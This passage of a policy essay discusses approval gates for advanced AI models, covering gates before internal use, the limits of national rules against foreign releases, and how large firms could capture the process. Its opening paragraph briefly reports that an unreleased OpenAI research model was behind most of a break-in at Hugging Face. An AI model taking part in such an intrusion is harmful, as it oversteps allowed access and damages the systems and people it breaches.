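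Some dangers arise before a model comes up for release approval. The OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so an approval rule for releases would not have stopped the break-in. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally. A second approval gate before internal use would help, as would evaluators who can see what the company does between releases. Companies object that outside approval for every experiment would slow research, including safety research. A regulator could limit the delay by requiring approval only when a model gets new powers, such as access to the internet or to the company's own code.

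A national approval gate also can't stop a release from another country. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the British government has proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere and test their systems. A company that wants British customers might cooperate, but these powers would do little against one that posts its weights on a foreign website. Britain wants common international safeguards before it passes its own AI law, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get them, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

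Opponents argue that national gates only hold back the countries that adopt them. This is a good argument against gating abilities that people can already download, but it is weaker for the most advanced models, where even a short delay lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer. Countries that waited for a worldwide agreement before gating those models would lose that extra time.

Established companies may also shape an approval gate to keep competitors out. A $20 million approval costs a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1% of its revenue, but it costs a start-up that earns $10 million twice its revenue. Large companies can also spare experts to lend to the regulator, and these experts may come to share their employers' view of what counts as safe. Sandboxes have a similar problem, because an exemption for one company gives it a head start over rivals that must still obey the rule.

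Regulators can reduce these advantages while keeping the approval gate. They can require approval only for models with dangerous abilities, which few start-ups can build from scratch, and base fees on revenue. The EU gives smaller companies priority in its sandboxes, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that draft rules would let them take part free. Publishing the standard and the reasons for each decision would help most, because a rejected company could then compare its case with approved ones, which the secrecy of the current American framework prevents.
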